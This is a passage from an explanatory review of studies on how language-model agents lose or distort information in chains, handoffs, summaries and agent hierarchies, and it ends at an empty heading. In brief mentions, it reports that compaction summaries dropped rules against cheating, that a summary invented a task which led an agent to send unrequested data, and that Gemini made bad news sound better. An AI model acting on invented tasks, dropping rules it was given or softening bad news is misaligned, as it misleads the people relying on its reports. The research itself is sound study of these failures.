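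The tests show that leading models from early 2026 still distorted most kinds of document when the task required them to keep everything. The tests do not measure how much those models would lose when relaying a text, because reorganising a document is harder than copying it. The scores could also overstate how well the models did. When GPT 5.4 reviewed a sample of the edits, it judged that the models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one case in six, and a partial change is easier to reverse.

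The best models' average loss after 20 edits was 25%, which IT Brew inaccurately described as corrupting data "about one-quarter of the time". Laban and colleagues advise readers to consider the amount of text and the number of edits in their test when interpreting the scores.

In the test, the final score improved from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4. Models released since then may do considerably better. The high loss rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are best read as historical results, but the conditions that made those models better or worse may still matter.

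### How strong is the evidence for each condition?

| Condition | Observed effect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Final scores from 10 to 81 on the same edits | 19 models and 52 kinds of document |
| Instruction | Requests for accuracy slow the loss | Separate translation and rumour experiments, each with one older model |
| Language | Loss through Thai is several times as fast as through French | Two small models and three kinds of text |
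| Temperature | Higher settings speed up the loss in translation | One small model and 30 articles |
| Mixture of models | No consistent direction | Two or three small models |

The evidence on instructions is stronger than the table alone suggests, because Perez and colleagues found in six models that open-ended tasks pulled texts more strongly towards common values than rephrasing did. But all these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. One could measure it by repeating the DELEGATE-52 edits with and without an explicit ban on changing anything else.

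The condition with the best evidence does not always have the largest effect. In the news chains that passed through Thai, replacing Mistral with Llama cut the loss rate by about half, but keeping Mistral and switching from Thai to French cut it by about four fifths. Mistral and Llama were similar in size. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed far more in the editing test, and no experiment here compares languages across models that differ that much.

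## What is lost when agents hand on unfinished work?

The chains described so far began with a finished text, which contained everything the models could lose. An agent that stops partway through a job has to decide what its successor needs to know, and it may not have worked that out yet. If its handoff note lacks an important fact, the agent may have known it and left it out, or never understood it. On most real tasks nobody can tell which, because there is no list of what the agent should have learned.

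For *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built small artificial tasks that come with such a list. The experiment compares one agent that learns from eight attempts with a chain of eight agents that make one attempt each. Each agent in the chain leaves its successor a note of at most 300 characters, roughly 50 words.

### A world with hidden rules

Liu calls each task a world and each attempt a life. A world is a program that shows a screen of text, and the agent replies with one to five short actions. The agent does not know the rules or the goal. A row of five marks on the screen shows the agent's progress, and the score for a life is the highest mark the agent reaches.

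One of the worlds has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show which settings the dials need by being off, dim, bright or blinking. Pressing one button starts a timed process and gives the agent its first mark. Pressing the other completes the process if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move in between. If three moves pass without a correct completion, the life ends. The agent reaches the goal after four completions. An agent that experiments can watch the lamps and notice when a life ends, but it must infer what caused each change.

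Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, and a series of moves that wins in one version works in another at most 5% of the time. A note is therefore useful only if it contains something true in every version. The names on the screen are invented words, so the models cannot rely on knowledge from training.

The 56 worlds contain 323 facts, five to eight in each. Every world also has a "designer's note" that gives all its rules within 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model Liu used to check the worlds, almost never reached the goal when it had no note (0.6% of lives), but the designer's note raised its success rate to 95.8%. So 300 characters are enough to convey the rules, although several complete designer's notes needed rewording before the model could use them. Liu discarded worlds that the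 model could solve without a note or could not solve with one, so the experiment covers only tasks where a good note makes a large difference.

### Four ways to pass on experience

Liu ran four kinds of sequence, each eight lives long. All four met the same versions of a world in the same order.

| Sequence | What the player receives | What the writer of a note can read |
|---|---|---|
| R: ordinary notes | The latest 300-character note | The note it received and its own life |
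| C: notes from the record | The latest 300-character note | The note it received, its own life and the record of every earlier life |
| F: uncut record | The record of every earlier life | No notes |
| M: one agent | Its own full history | No notes |

The record contains every screen and action but not the agents' reasoning. In sequence C, an agent sees the earlier records only after it has finished playing, when it writes its note. Liu averaged the scores over lives 5 to 8, when the agents had had time to learn.

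### All six models lost something

The table gives average scores out of 5. Liu also measured how well each model did in a single life, either with no information or with the designer's note.

| Model | No information | Ordinary notes (R) | One agent (M) | Designer's note | Loss (M − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 |
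| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 |

Every model did worse in the chain than as a single agent, and none of the 95% intervals for the loss includes zero. The loss was between 19% and 48% of what each model gained from experience. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain scored about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored only about as well as a single agent after 2.5 lives, and for DeepSeek, after 3. The chains learned more slowly than single agents but were still improving at the end.

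The four weaker models lost less from handing work over than from working without the designer's note. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.59 marks in the chain, but even with its whole history it scored 2.09 marks less than with the note.

The six models come from only two providers, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek results cover 31 of the worlds. Liu is the preprint's only author and has not released the code, so other researchers cannot yet rerun the experiment exactly. The worlds are also small and synthetic, and Liu does not claim that the loss would be the same size in real work.

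### Splitting the loss into three parts

The four sequences let Liu divide the loss:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The equation is always true because $F$ and $C$ cancel out. It is informative because each bracket compares two sequences that differ in one respect. $M - F$ is the loss from changing the agent, $F - C$ is the loss from compressing the record once into 300 characters, and $C - R$ is what Liu calls the cost of compressing repeatedly.

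Liu ran all four sequences only on the ten worlds where each of three models had lost most. On its ten worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with ordinary notes, 3.47 with notes from the record, 4.29 with the uncut record and 4.24 as a single agent. This gives

$$2.59 = -0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82$$

and the last part is 70% of the total.

| Model | Loss (M − R) | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression |
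|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Repeated compression accounts for 82% of Astra's loss, but this is hard to compare with Sol's 70% because fresh Astra agents with the uncut record did better than the agent that had played every life. That makes Astra's total loss smaller and each share of it larger. If the loss is measured from the uncut record instead, the two kinds of compression lowered Astra's score by 1.80 marks, and repeated compression accounts for 60% of that. For Terra, repeated compression was not the largest part of the loss by either measure.

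Liu concludes that nothing is lost when the agent changes. The averages support this, but they come from only ten worlds and are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −0.57 to 0.53 for Sol and from −0.25 to 0.84 for Terra, so a moderate loss is still possible.

### Results beyond the worst worlds

Choosing worlds by their loss can exaggerate the benefit of writing from the record. Some of the worlds with the largest gaps will have been chosen because their ordinary notes happened to do badly, and a second attempt would tend to do better even if nothing changed. This effect probably explains only a small part of the 1.82-mark benefit for Sol. When Liu reran the ten worlds with two differently worded requests for a 300-character note, the scores were 1.57 and 1.98, close to the original 1.65.

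The wider results avoid or reduce the problem. On all 56 worlds, notes from the record raised Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, regaining 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%. Liu also ran 29 worlds with Astra, where the notes regained 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost.

Sol's ten worst worlds account for about 72% of its total loss. On the other 46, the average loss works out to about 0.22 marks, of which notes from the record regained only about 0.08.

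The loss was largest on worlds that took a model several lives to learn. Sol lost 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds that it solved within two lives as a single agent, 0.62 on the 20 that it solved in its third or fourth life, and 1.01 on the 23 that took it longer or that it never solved. The weaker models lost little on the kind of world that was hardest for Sol, because they learned little there even with their whole history. They lost more on worlds that Sol found easy.

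### Why missing facts stay missing

Liu had another model read each note and answer a multiple-choice question about every fact in that world. Each fact counted as right, wrong or absent. A second model agreed with 91% of the judgements it checked.

When a note had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time for Sol and 87% for Astra. When a fact was absent, it appeared in the next note only 14% of the time for Sol and 15% for Astra. Both models' notes levelled off with about half the facts right.

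These rates roughly predict that level, by the same reasoning as in the earlier example of hedges that models drop and add. With Sol, a correct fact has an 11% chance of disappearing or becoming wrong at each note, and an absent one has a 14% chance of appearing. Gains and losses balance when the share of correct facts is $0.14/(0.14+0.11)$, or 56%. Even with 89% retention per note, only 44% of the facts in the first note would stay correct through seven more.

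A fact already in the note is easy to keep, because the next writer only has to copy it. If a fact is missing, the next agent has to discover it within one life, and some rules are almost impossible to see in that time. In the world with the dials, an agent might see a lamp blink just before its life ends and write down a guess about what went wrong. The next agent might see the same lamp shine steadily with a different dial setting. Someone who compared the two lives could work out that the lamp indicates the setting, but the second agent has only the first agent's guess.

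The contents of the notes fit this explanation. On Sol's high-loss worlds, the text in late notes was 16% true general rules, 18% false claims and 65% descriptions of events in a single game. On ten worlds without a loss, true general rules made up 44%.

When the writers could read the whole record, they supplied missing facts more often. On the 12 worlds graded for Sol, the chance that the next note would supply a missing fact rose from 8% to 16%, and the share of facts that late notes had right rose from 24% to 47%. Astra's improvement, on nine worlds, was smaller, from 40% to 54%.

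### Longer notes

Liu also tested longer notes with Sol on its ten worst worlds.

| Maximum length in characters | Ordinary notes | Notes from the record |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.65 | 3.47 |
| 600 | 2.48 | Not reported |
| 1,500 | 3.83 | 3.47 |
| 3,000 | 3.65 | Not reported |

Liu argues that the 300-character limit does not cause most of the loss, because a writer with the full record does much better within the same limit. But the table also shows that a longer limit was enough to prevent that loss. At 1,500 characters, ordinary notes did slightly better than notes from the record, although each writer still had only the previous note and one life. Repeated compression therefore did not measurably lower Sol's score at that length. It lowered the score by 1.82 marks at 300 characters, and its share of the loss could differ at other limits.

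The other two models show a similar pattern. Ordinary 1,500-character notes scored 3.97 for Astra and 2.31 for Terra, while 300-character notes from the record scored 4.18 and 2.37. Liu suggests that a longer note partly replaces the record because it has room for observations the writer cannot yet explain.

Changing the writer's instructions had much less effect. Sol scored 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the note it had received, and 1.57 when Liu asked for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. At 600 characters, the list scored 1.95, worse than the ordinary note's 2.48. At 1,500 characters, a note that was supposed to say which rules the agent had verified and to record unexplained observations scored 3.49, again below the ordinary note.

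### Rewriting or missing evidence?

The term "repeated compression" suggests that information disappears because agents keep rewriting it, as in a retelling chain. Liu's comparison mixes this cause with another, which is that some information was never in a note. The better-informed writer can restore a fact that an earlier note contained and a later one dropped, but it can also combine observations from several lives to find a rule that no earlier writer knew.

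Liu attributes the distortion mainly to missing evidence, which fits the theory of iterated learning. This explanation gains support because correct facts persisted at a high rate and asking agents to revise the old note had only a weak effect. But the rise in newly supplied facts does not distinguish missing evidence from rewriting as the cause, because some of those facts may have been in earlier notes. Sequence C does not remove rewriting either, since its writers still see the previous note alongside the record.

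One could separate the causes by giving a writer all the earlier notes but none of the earlier records. The writer could then restore anything lost in rewriting, but would see no new evidence. If its notes were little better than ordinary ones, missing evidence would explain most of the loss. Until someone runs this test, the 70% and 82% are best read as the benefit of access to the record, whether that comes from restoring lost details or from seeing more evidence.

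### Repeated summaries of known facts

When an agent has the information from the start, any loss comes from summarising rather than from missing evidence. Once the agent's history outgrows its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), the software replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), deployed agents build each new summary on the previous one because going back to the full history every time would take a lot of computation.

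Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 project rules, such as a ban on a popular caching program, into a simulated conversation of 88 turns. 91% of the rules remained after one summary, 62% after two, and 46% after three. But each summary was also shorter than the last, going from a ninth of the original length to a thirty-first. A single summary of the final length might have lost as many rules, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of repeated summarizing. Zahn and Chana use the result to argue for a storage system they designed.

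The same trend appears in longer, more realistic runs. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt called for constraints that should persist. Some of the increase may come from differences in which models wrote the early and late summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51, so the average would rise if models that omit more rules also wrote more of the late summaries.

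Losing the rules had little effect on the agents' scores. Salle and colleagues explain that the programs the agents had written were still on disk, where the agents could read them again, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult did not improve scores on any of their three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one. In Liu's experiment, by contrast, the writer of the note always had the record in front of it and did not have to decide to look it up.

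Two smaller results show how much the loss can vary. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 12 facts spread through a long document. With repeated summaries, the model recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, compared with about 95% when it could search the original text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent whose accumulated notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one rewrite. The agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, lower than with no notes at all.

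Summaries can also gain content. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced the entries in 667 summaries back to their sources. They found no source for 67.7% of the open tasks on the summaries' to-do lists. This figure is an upper bound, partly because the user's original request did not count as a source. Each summary had about four unsupported plans and decisions. Only about a fifth of these reappeared in the next summary, so the model kept writing new ones. In one run, a friend had asked for certain films, and the summary turned this into a task to send "the comma-separated movie list". The agent then sent every title it had found.

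### Chains of people

Liu modelled the experiment on an earlier experiment with people, which had a different result. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, recruited 80 people for ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then left a message for the next player. Each person's bonus depended partly on how well the next player did.

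Later players completed more levels, gaining about 1.5 levels per generation across the ten games. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person playing alone with unlimited lives, and used about the same number of lives. Liu's chains needed eight lives to learn what a single agent learned in about four.

The difference does not show that people are better at handing over knowledge, because the conditions also differed. The human players had two lives before they wrote, so they could compare two attempts. They played the same levels as their predecessors and could therefore pass on a route as well as a rule. Their message box already contained the previous message, and the messages grew from a median of two sentences to six.

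Liu's tests help narrow down which of these differences matters. Asking Sol to revise the previous note barely helped, but allowing a longer note helped a great deal, so having more room to write is a likelier explanation than being able to edit the message. No one has yet tested people on Liu's worlds.

The human comparison also has weaknesses. Tessler and colleagues took the individual players from an earlier study that recruited on a different site, and these players had unlimited lives, which may have led them to take more risks. They also restarted from the last level they had reached, while each new person in a chain started from the first level. This should have disadvantaged the chains, which makes their performance more impressive.

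In a finding similar to Liu's, when a player failed early in a game that the previous player had finished, the useful message often survived, and the next player could complete the game again. Players who did badly made fewer changes to the text.

### Interrupted coding tasks

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) studied handoffs in more realistic work. They had an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B start on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in software projects. They interrupted the agent at set points, such as its first edit or its first test result, which produced 181 handoffs. Another agent then continued from the same files.

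The successor always had the original task description and the files. Depending on the condition, it also received the full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, a structured note with fixed headings, or nothing more. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the median number of events in brackets. An event is one action by the agent or one response from its tools.

| Successor | Files only | Full log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
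|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

Successors given the first agent's full log needed 57–59% fewer events, and those given its notes needed 20–46% fewer. The effect on success was smaller. The log significantly raised the share of solved tasks for all three successors, but the notes did so only for Devstral.

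In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the first agent had already solved the task and the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. The 110 handoffs where the work was unfinished and nothing else was broken are closer to Liu's question. In those 110, the free-form notes raised the success rate by 4.5 percentage points for Qwen and 2.7 for Devstral, but lowered it by 1.8 for Gemma, a difference of only two tasks.

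The full log did at least as well as the notes in all three rows, which agrees with Liu's finding that one compression does some harm. The notes added about 2,600 characters to the successor's first prompt, compared with about 80,000 for the log, but they were still about nine times as long as Liu's notes. The study covers only one handoff per task, so it can't test whether repeated compression does more harm.

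Some cases show what a note can leave out. In one task from the testing tool pytest, the successor succeeded with the full log or the free-form summary but failed with the structured note, which left it unclear whether the first agent's tests had passed. In another task, only the successor with the full log succeeded. KC and Budathoki ran each combination once in the main study, so some of these results may be due to chance.

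A coding agent can often recover a missing detail by rereading the files or rerunning the tests, so the loss may show up as extra work before it shows up as failure. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found a similar link in agents that continued from a summary. Among failed runs, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had left out something critical. The agents in Liu's chains could not recover details this way because they could not return to an earlier life.

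## What do the chain results predict for deep agent hierarchies?

In an agent hierarchy, an agent divides a task, hands the parts to agents below it, and combines their reports. Those agents can divide their parts in the same way. The chain experiments suggest that such a system would lose hedges, background and isolated findings within a few levels but mostly keep the main task and the main figures. This is largely an extrapolation. Several recent papers measure a single handoff or model many handoffs, but none discussed here followed particular details down through several levels and back up.

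In an invented example, a company wants to know what it would cost to end its 125 supplier contracts, except those that expire this year anyway. The top agent instructs five agents, each of them instructs five more, and each of those instructs another five. The 125 agents at the bottom each read one contract and report its exit fee.

### The round trip

With $d$ levels below the top agent, an instruction takes $d$ briefs to reach the bottom and a finding takes $d$ reports to return. Each brief or report is a retelling, so the round trip has up to $2d$ of them. An agent that forwards a text unchanged saves one, and the top agent's answer to the company adds one. If each retelling keeps 90% of the details and $d = 3$, the share that survives is

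$$0.9^{2d} = 0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

Few details have to travel both down and up the hierarchy, though. The exclusion of expiring contracts only has to travel down, and it reaches a given bottom agent with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%. An exit fee only has to travel up, and it also has a 73% chance of arriving. The 53% is the chance that both arrive.

The calculation treats errors in the brief going down and the report coming up as independent, but a faulty brief also affects what gets reported. A bottom agent that never received the exclusion will report a fee for a contract that expires this year. Even if that report is accurate and reaches the top unchanged, the company's total will still be too high.

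The 90% figure is an assumption. A constant rate also fitted the library chains less well than the earlier mixture, in which nine details were safe and 17 fragile ones each had a 20% chance of disappearing at every step.

| Retellings | Every detail has a 90% chance per step | Nine safe details, 17 fragile ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 68% |
| 6 | 53% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 35% |

Over six retellings, the constant rate and the mixture give almost the same average number of surviving details, but they differ in which details are likely to survive. At the constant rate, every detail has a 53% chance, whereas in the mixture nine are certain to survive and the other 17 have a 26% chance each. A hierarchy involves far fewer retellings than a chain needs to settle, so the steep early losses matter more than what remains after 100 steps. In the library article, hedges had a half-life of one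 retelling and percentages had a half-life of at most three, so three reports could remove most of them.

Agent systems in use are often shallower than the example. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 7,244 sessions of the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. Only 7.8% of the sessions created a subagent, and no subagent created another. A typical round trip to a subagent in these sessions is one brief and one report, which together would keep 81% of the information if each kept 90%. Systems in other fields may be deeper.

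### Different instructions, and other routes to the facts

Every step of a retelling chain has the same instruction, but in a hierarchy, agents near the top plan, those in the middle coordinate, and those at the bottom read or calculate. This variation could increase or reduce the losses. A single new instruction removed the anxiety from most of Ghafouri and Ferrara's anxious posts, so a loss rate measured in a uniform chain may not hold for even one step of a chain whose instructions vary.

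Agents in a hierarchy may also receive more than the brief from the level above. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for coordinating agents, every agent that assigns work receives the original task along with its own objective and descriptions of the tasks above it. A careless brief therefore could not erase the company's exclusion, although it could still distort anything a middle agent had added. The framework's reports include references to the evidence and a list of what remains unresolved, so an agent higher up can check a doubtful claim if it decides the claim is worth checking.

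An agent that can find a missing detail another way may only have to do more work. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) tested an agent that searches records of a computer's activity for the cause of faults. In one condition, the harness (the code that connects the model to its tools) cut off long results before the model saw them, affecting 40% of the results in a typical run. The agent still named the right cause in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 when the results arrived whole, but it made 68 tool calls instead of 53.

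By contrast, when a fault left evidence in only one place, the agent named the right cause in three of six runs with intact results and in none of five with damaged ones. A gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about one time in eight even if the damage made no difference, so this is only weak evidence that losing the only source of evidence caused the errors.

### Merging reports

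A chain has one text at each step, but an agent in the middle of a hierarchy has to combine several. Suppose that every report in the contract example has 500 words, and that each agent above the bottom cuts five reports to the length of one. This happens at three levels, so each original report keeps

$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{125}$$

of its space, or four words.

A single agent that read all 125 reports and wrote 500 words would also have four words for each, so the number of levels does not cause this. He proves more generally that if an agent that receives $b$ findings keeps each with probability $1/b$, then on average exactly one finding reaches the top, whatever the size or shape of the hierarchy. In the contract example, $125 \times 1/125 = 1$.

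A report 1/125 as long as its source material can keep more than 1/125 of the information. If 120 of 125 contracts have no exit fee, a report of about 500 words can cover those 120 in one sentence and use the rest of its space for the other five.

The levels do affect which details reach the final report. A single reader can compare all 125 fees and keep the largest. A middle agent sees only five, so it may keep a modest fee because it is the largest of those five, while another agent drops a bigger fee because its group has several large ones. The final report could then describe small fees in detail and omit large ones, even though every agent chose sensibly from the fees it saw.

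Merging reports can also lose an answer that depends on combining facts from different agents. In an example from Chu and Shen's *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types of connector, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the order and delivery match. Combining the two estimates still gives 50%, although combining the two facts would show whether they match.

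One test used 60 cases in which an order and a product had to match on several properties. When agents sent only their probability estimates, the best way of combining them gave 44 correct answers. When agents sent the specifications, a model that read them got all 60 right. A middle agent that replaces the facts with its own verdict can therefore make the right answer impossible to recover, however accurate the verdict is.

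A further test suggests that a report loses less when the brief tells the agent writing it what the reader needs. One agent had a table of up to 64 entries and another needed a single entry, with only 64 tokens available for their messages. The team answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent said which entry it wanted before the first replied, but only 74 when the first agent had to choose what to send without knowing the question. These were small synthetic tasks with one level of communication.

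### A formula for loss per level

He extends the merging calculation to agents that keep more than their proportional share. If an agent with $b$ findings keeps each with probability $Cb^{-\delta}$, then a hierarchy with $k$ levels of merging and $N$ findings at the bottom delivers, on average,

$$Y = C^k N^{1-\delta}$$

Here $C$ is the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone, and $\delta$ describes how quickly that chance falls as more findings arrive together. The second factor depends only on the size of the task. Splitting 125 findings into groups of five reduces the loss at each level, but combining them takes three levels, and $(5^{-\delta})^3 = 125^{-\delta}$, the same factor as for a single group of 125. Each extra level therefore only multiplies the chance of keeping a finding by another $C$.

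He estimated $C = 0.57$ and $\delta = 0.34$ from 600 runs of an agent that searches the web. For the contract example, the formula gives about 14 of the 125 findings if one agent reads all the reports, and 4.5 if the reports pass through three levels.

However, He infers the loss per level from how one agent used search results, not from measurements of a hierarchy. When a search returned just one result, the agent mentioned that result in its next turn 57% of the time, and He uses this as the share of findings that a level of reporting keeps. But a search result is not a report that another agent has written for the reader, and the agent should often ignore it. A search with a single hit may also be an unusually poor search. In the paper, He acknowledges that useless results count as losses and that whole reports may behave differently.

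The conclusion that adding levels can only lose findings also depends on the shape of the formula. Suppose an agent could combine up to eight short reports without losing any findings but lost many when combining 125. Groups of five would then lose nothing at any level, and the three-level hierarchy would clearly beat the single reader. He discusses this possibility but finds no such range in the search data. A test that gave agents five, 25 and 125 real reports to summarise and counted the findings that survived would show which shape is right.

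### When a lossy hierarchy still does better

Even if every handoff loses something, one agent may do worse, because models make more mistakes as the text they have to work with grows. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model this trade-off for a task with $L$ steps. A single agent accumulates material and becomes less reliable. A series of fresh agents avoids this but pays a price, $h$, at each handoff. If the error grows in proportion to the amount of text, a series in which each agent does one step wins when

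$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens each step adds, $s$ is the length of the handoff summary, and $\lambda$ is the extra error per token. They illustrate it with an agent that checks a list of transactions. With $k = 400$, $s = 300$, $\lambda = 0.000005$ and a handoff that lowers the chance of success by about 2% ($h = 0.02$), the right-hand side is 21.5. One agent should therefore handle up to 21 transactions, and a series does better from 22.

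Those values are invented, but Anchan and Sen also measured the two effects separately for one model on a similar ledger task. They predicted that a series of agents doing five steps each would overtake a single agent at about ten steps. The series did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. They ran no task shorter than 20 steps, so they did not observe where the series overtakes the single agent. The agents worked in sequence, and none had to merge reports from several others.

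*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) offers some evidence from an actual hierarchy. Failures of coordination and communication affected 0.7% of runs of its hierarchical system, ORCH, and up to 7.1% for the four systems it was compared with. Bad division of the work was a much larger problem, causing failures in 8.4% of runs when human experts had designed the hierarchy and 21.0% when a language model had. These figures count failed runs, so they do not measure how many details the reports lost in successful runs.

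In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report that errors became rarer along short chains. Three agents in turn wrote about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. A score for unsupported statements fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the third, while accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, so a later agent could restore what the previous one had dropped.

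The improvement may have little to do with passing the text along. The average score for Llama 3 70B matches the average for third agents to six decimal places, and the score for GPT-5.3 equals the average for first agents, so evidently GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third. The fall in scores could then reflect a change to a model that scores better on this measure. Rotating the order of the models would separate the two explanations. The topics were also general knowledge, which a model can supply from its training, but it can't supply a detail like the exit fee in a private contract that way.

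### Theories of human hierarchies

The economists Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), described similar losses in human organisations. They argued that orders change as they pass down through officials and that information changes as it passes up. Officials have to leave things out because their superiors cannot read everything, and their own interests can affect what they omit.

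Oliver Williamson turned this into a formula in "Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size" (1967), drawing on Bartlett's experiments with retold stories. He assumed that each level carries out a fixed share, $\alpha$, of what the level above intends. With $n$ levels including the top, the bottom level carries out $\alpha^{n-1}$ of what the top intends. For $\alpha = 0.9$ and four levels, this is 73%, the same as in the downward half of the contract example. Williamson used this loss to explain why firms do not grow without limit.

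The arithmetic applies to agents more readily than the explanation does. Officials may hide bad news to protect their careers, a motive models don't have. Models can still make bad news sound better, as Gemini did with the anxious posts, but this probably comes from training, so changing the incentives within the hierarchy may not affect it.

Officials at different levels differ, so a sceptical manager may undo the exaggeration of an eager subordinate. If every agent in a hierarchy runs on the same model, they all tend to err in the same direction, so small changes add up. But an agent can easily attach the complete source to its report, and another agent can search it in seconds. An official in 1967 could forward a file too, but the superior rarely had time to read it.

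### Orders

The main task should reach the bottom of a hierarchy, but exclusions, background and reasons should become rarer with each brief. An agent that receives only "report the exit fee" has no cause to suspect that something is missing, because the instruction makes sense on its own.

*PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests whether models can write the prompts for a team of subagents, and measures how often a single brief omits background that a subagent needs. The rate was 12.1% to 38.7% for subagents that do the work and 17.3% to 44.9% for those that review it. If three successive briefs each had an omission rate of 12.1% and nothing restored the background, 68% of bottom agents would still receive it. At a rate of 38.7%, 23% of them would.

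A less direct estimate by He, based on 1,012 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, gives a lower loss, with 6.1% of briefs leading to work that misses what the sender wanted. At that rate, 83% of orders would still be on target after three briefs. The records showed only whether a run contained a misunderstanding, so He had to infer the rate per brief from the number of handoffs, which varied enough to be informative in only two of the five systems. In the other three, the calculation attributes most misunderstandings to something other than the number of briefs.

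Instructions may survive retelling better than reports do. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Dexing Liu, 2026) found that agents retained an average of 96% of key points per relay for instructions and 86% for data they had to compress. The request to compress could account for the whole difference. The preprint also comes from a company that promotes its own relay protocol, and it reports 100% for that protocol in every scenario, so these numbers need independent confirmation.

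### Warnings

The evidence is mixed on whether warnings survive retelling. In Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains, ChatGPT was far more likely to keep a warning of danger than neutral information. But warnings are often hedged and conditional, such as "the supplier may demand full payment if we give notice before June", and retelling tends to remove hedges and weaken strong feelings.

The top agent will most likely still report a risk of extra payments but omit how serious it is and when it applies. That could harm the company as much as losing the warning altogether, because avoiding the payment depends on the June date.

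Merging also makes a complete loss more likely, because a warning in one contract competes for space with 124 other reports. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) makes the plausible claim that a summariser can remove a critical warning, but reports no measurement of it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains involved no merging.

### Minority findings

A finding that appears in one report should disappear much more often than one that appears in many, even if the agents treat every sentence equally. Suppose a merging agent keeps each statement from each of its five reports with probability 0.3. After three rounds of merging, a fact that only one bottom agent found reaches the top with probability $0.3^3$, or 2.7%.

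A fact in all 125 reports has many more chances. If $q_t$ is the probability that a report contains the fact after $t$ levels of merging, then

$$q_{t+1} = 1 - (1 - 0.3\,q_t)^5$$

Starting from $q_0 = 1$, this gives 83%, 76% and 73%. The common fact is therefore about 27 times as likely to reach the top, although no agent is biased toward it. Real agents may narrow the gap by picking out exceptions, or widen it by treating agreement as a sign of truth.

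Debates between agents suggest that agents often defer to the majority. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of open models discuss questions over several rounds. A correct minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of cases and succeeded in 5.8%. On ethics questions, the figures were 28.8% and 1.9%. Correct minorities failed more often in groups of seven than in groups of three. Adding a hierarchy did not significantly reduce failures overall.

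Following the majority can also preserve correct answers. Groups that began with a correct majority kept the right answer in 35.0% of all cases and abandoned it in 3.6%. The debates support the prediction most directly for hierarchies where several agents check the same thing, because debating agents disagree about the same question. In the contract example, the bottom agents read different documents. One contract with an unusual fee does not contradict the other 124, so a merging agent has no reason to treat it as a mistake.

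### Headline figures

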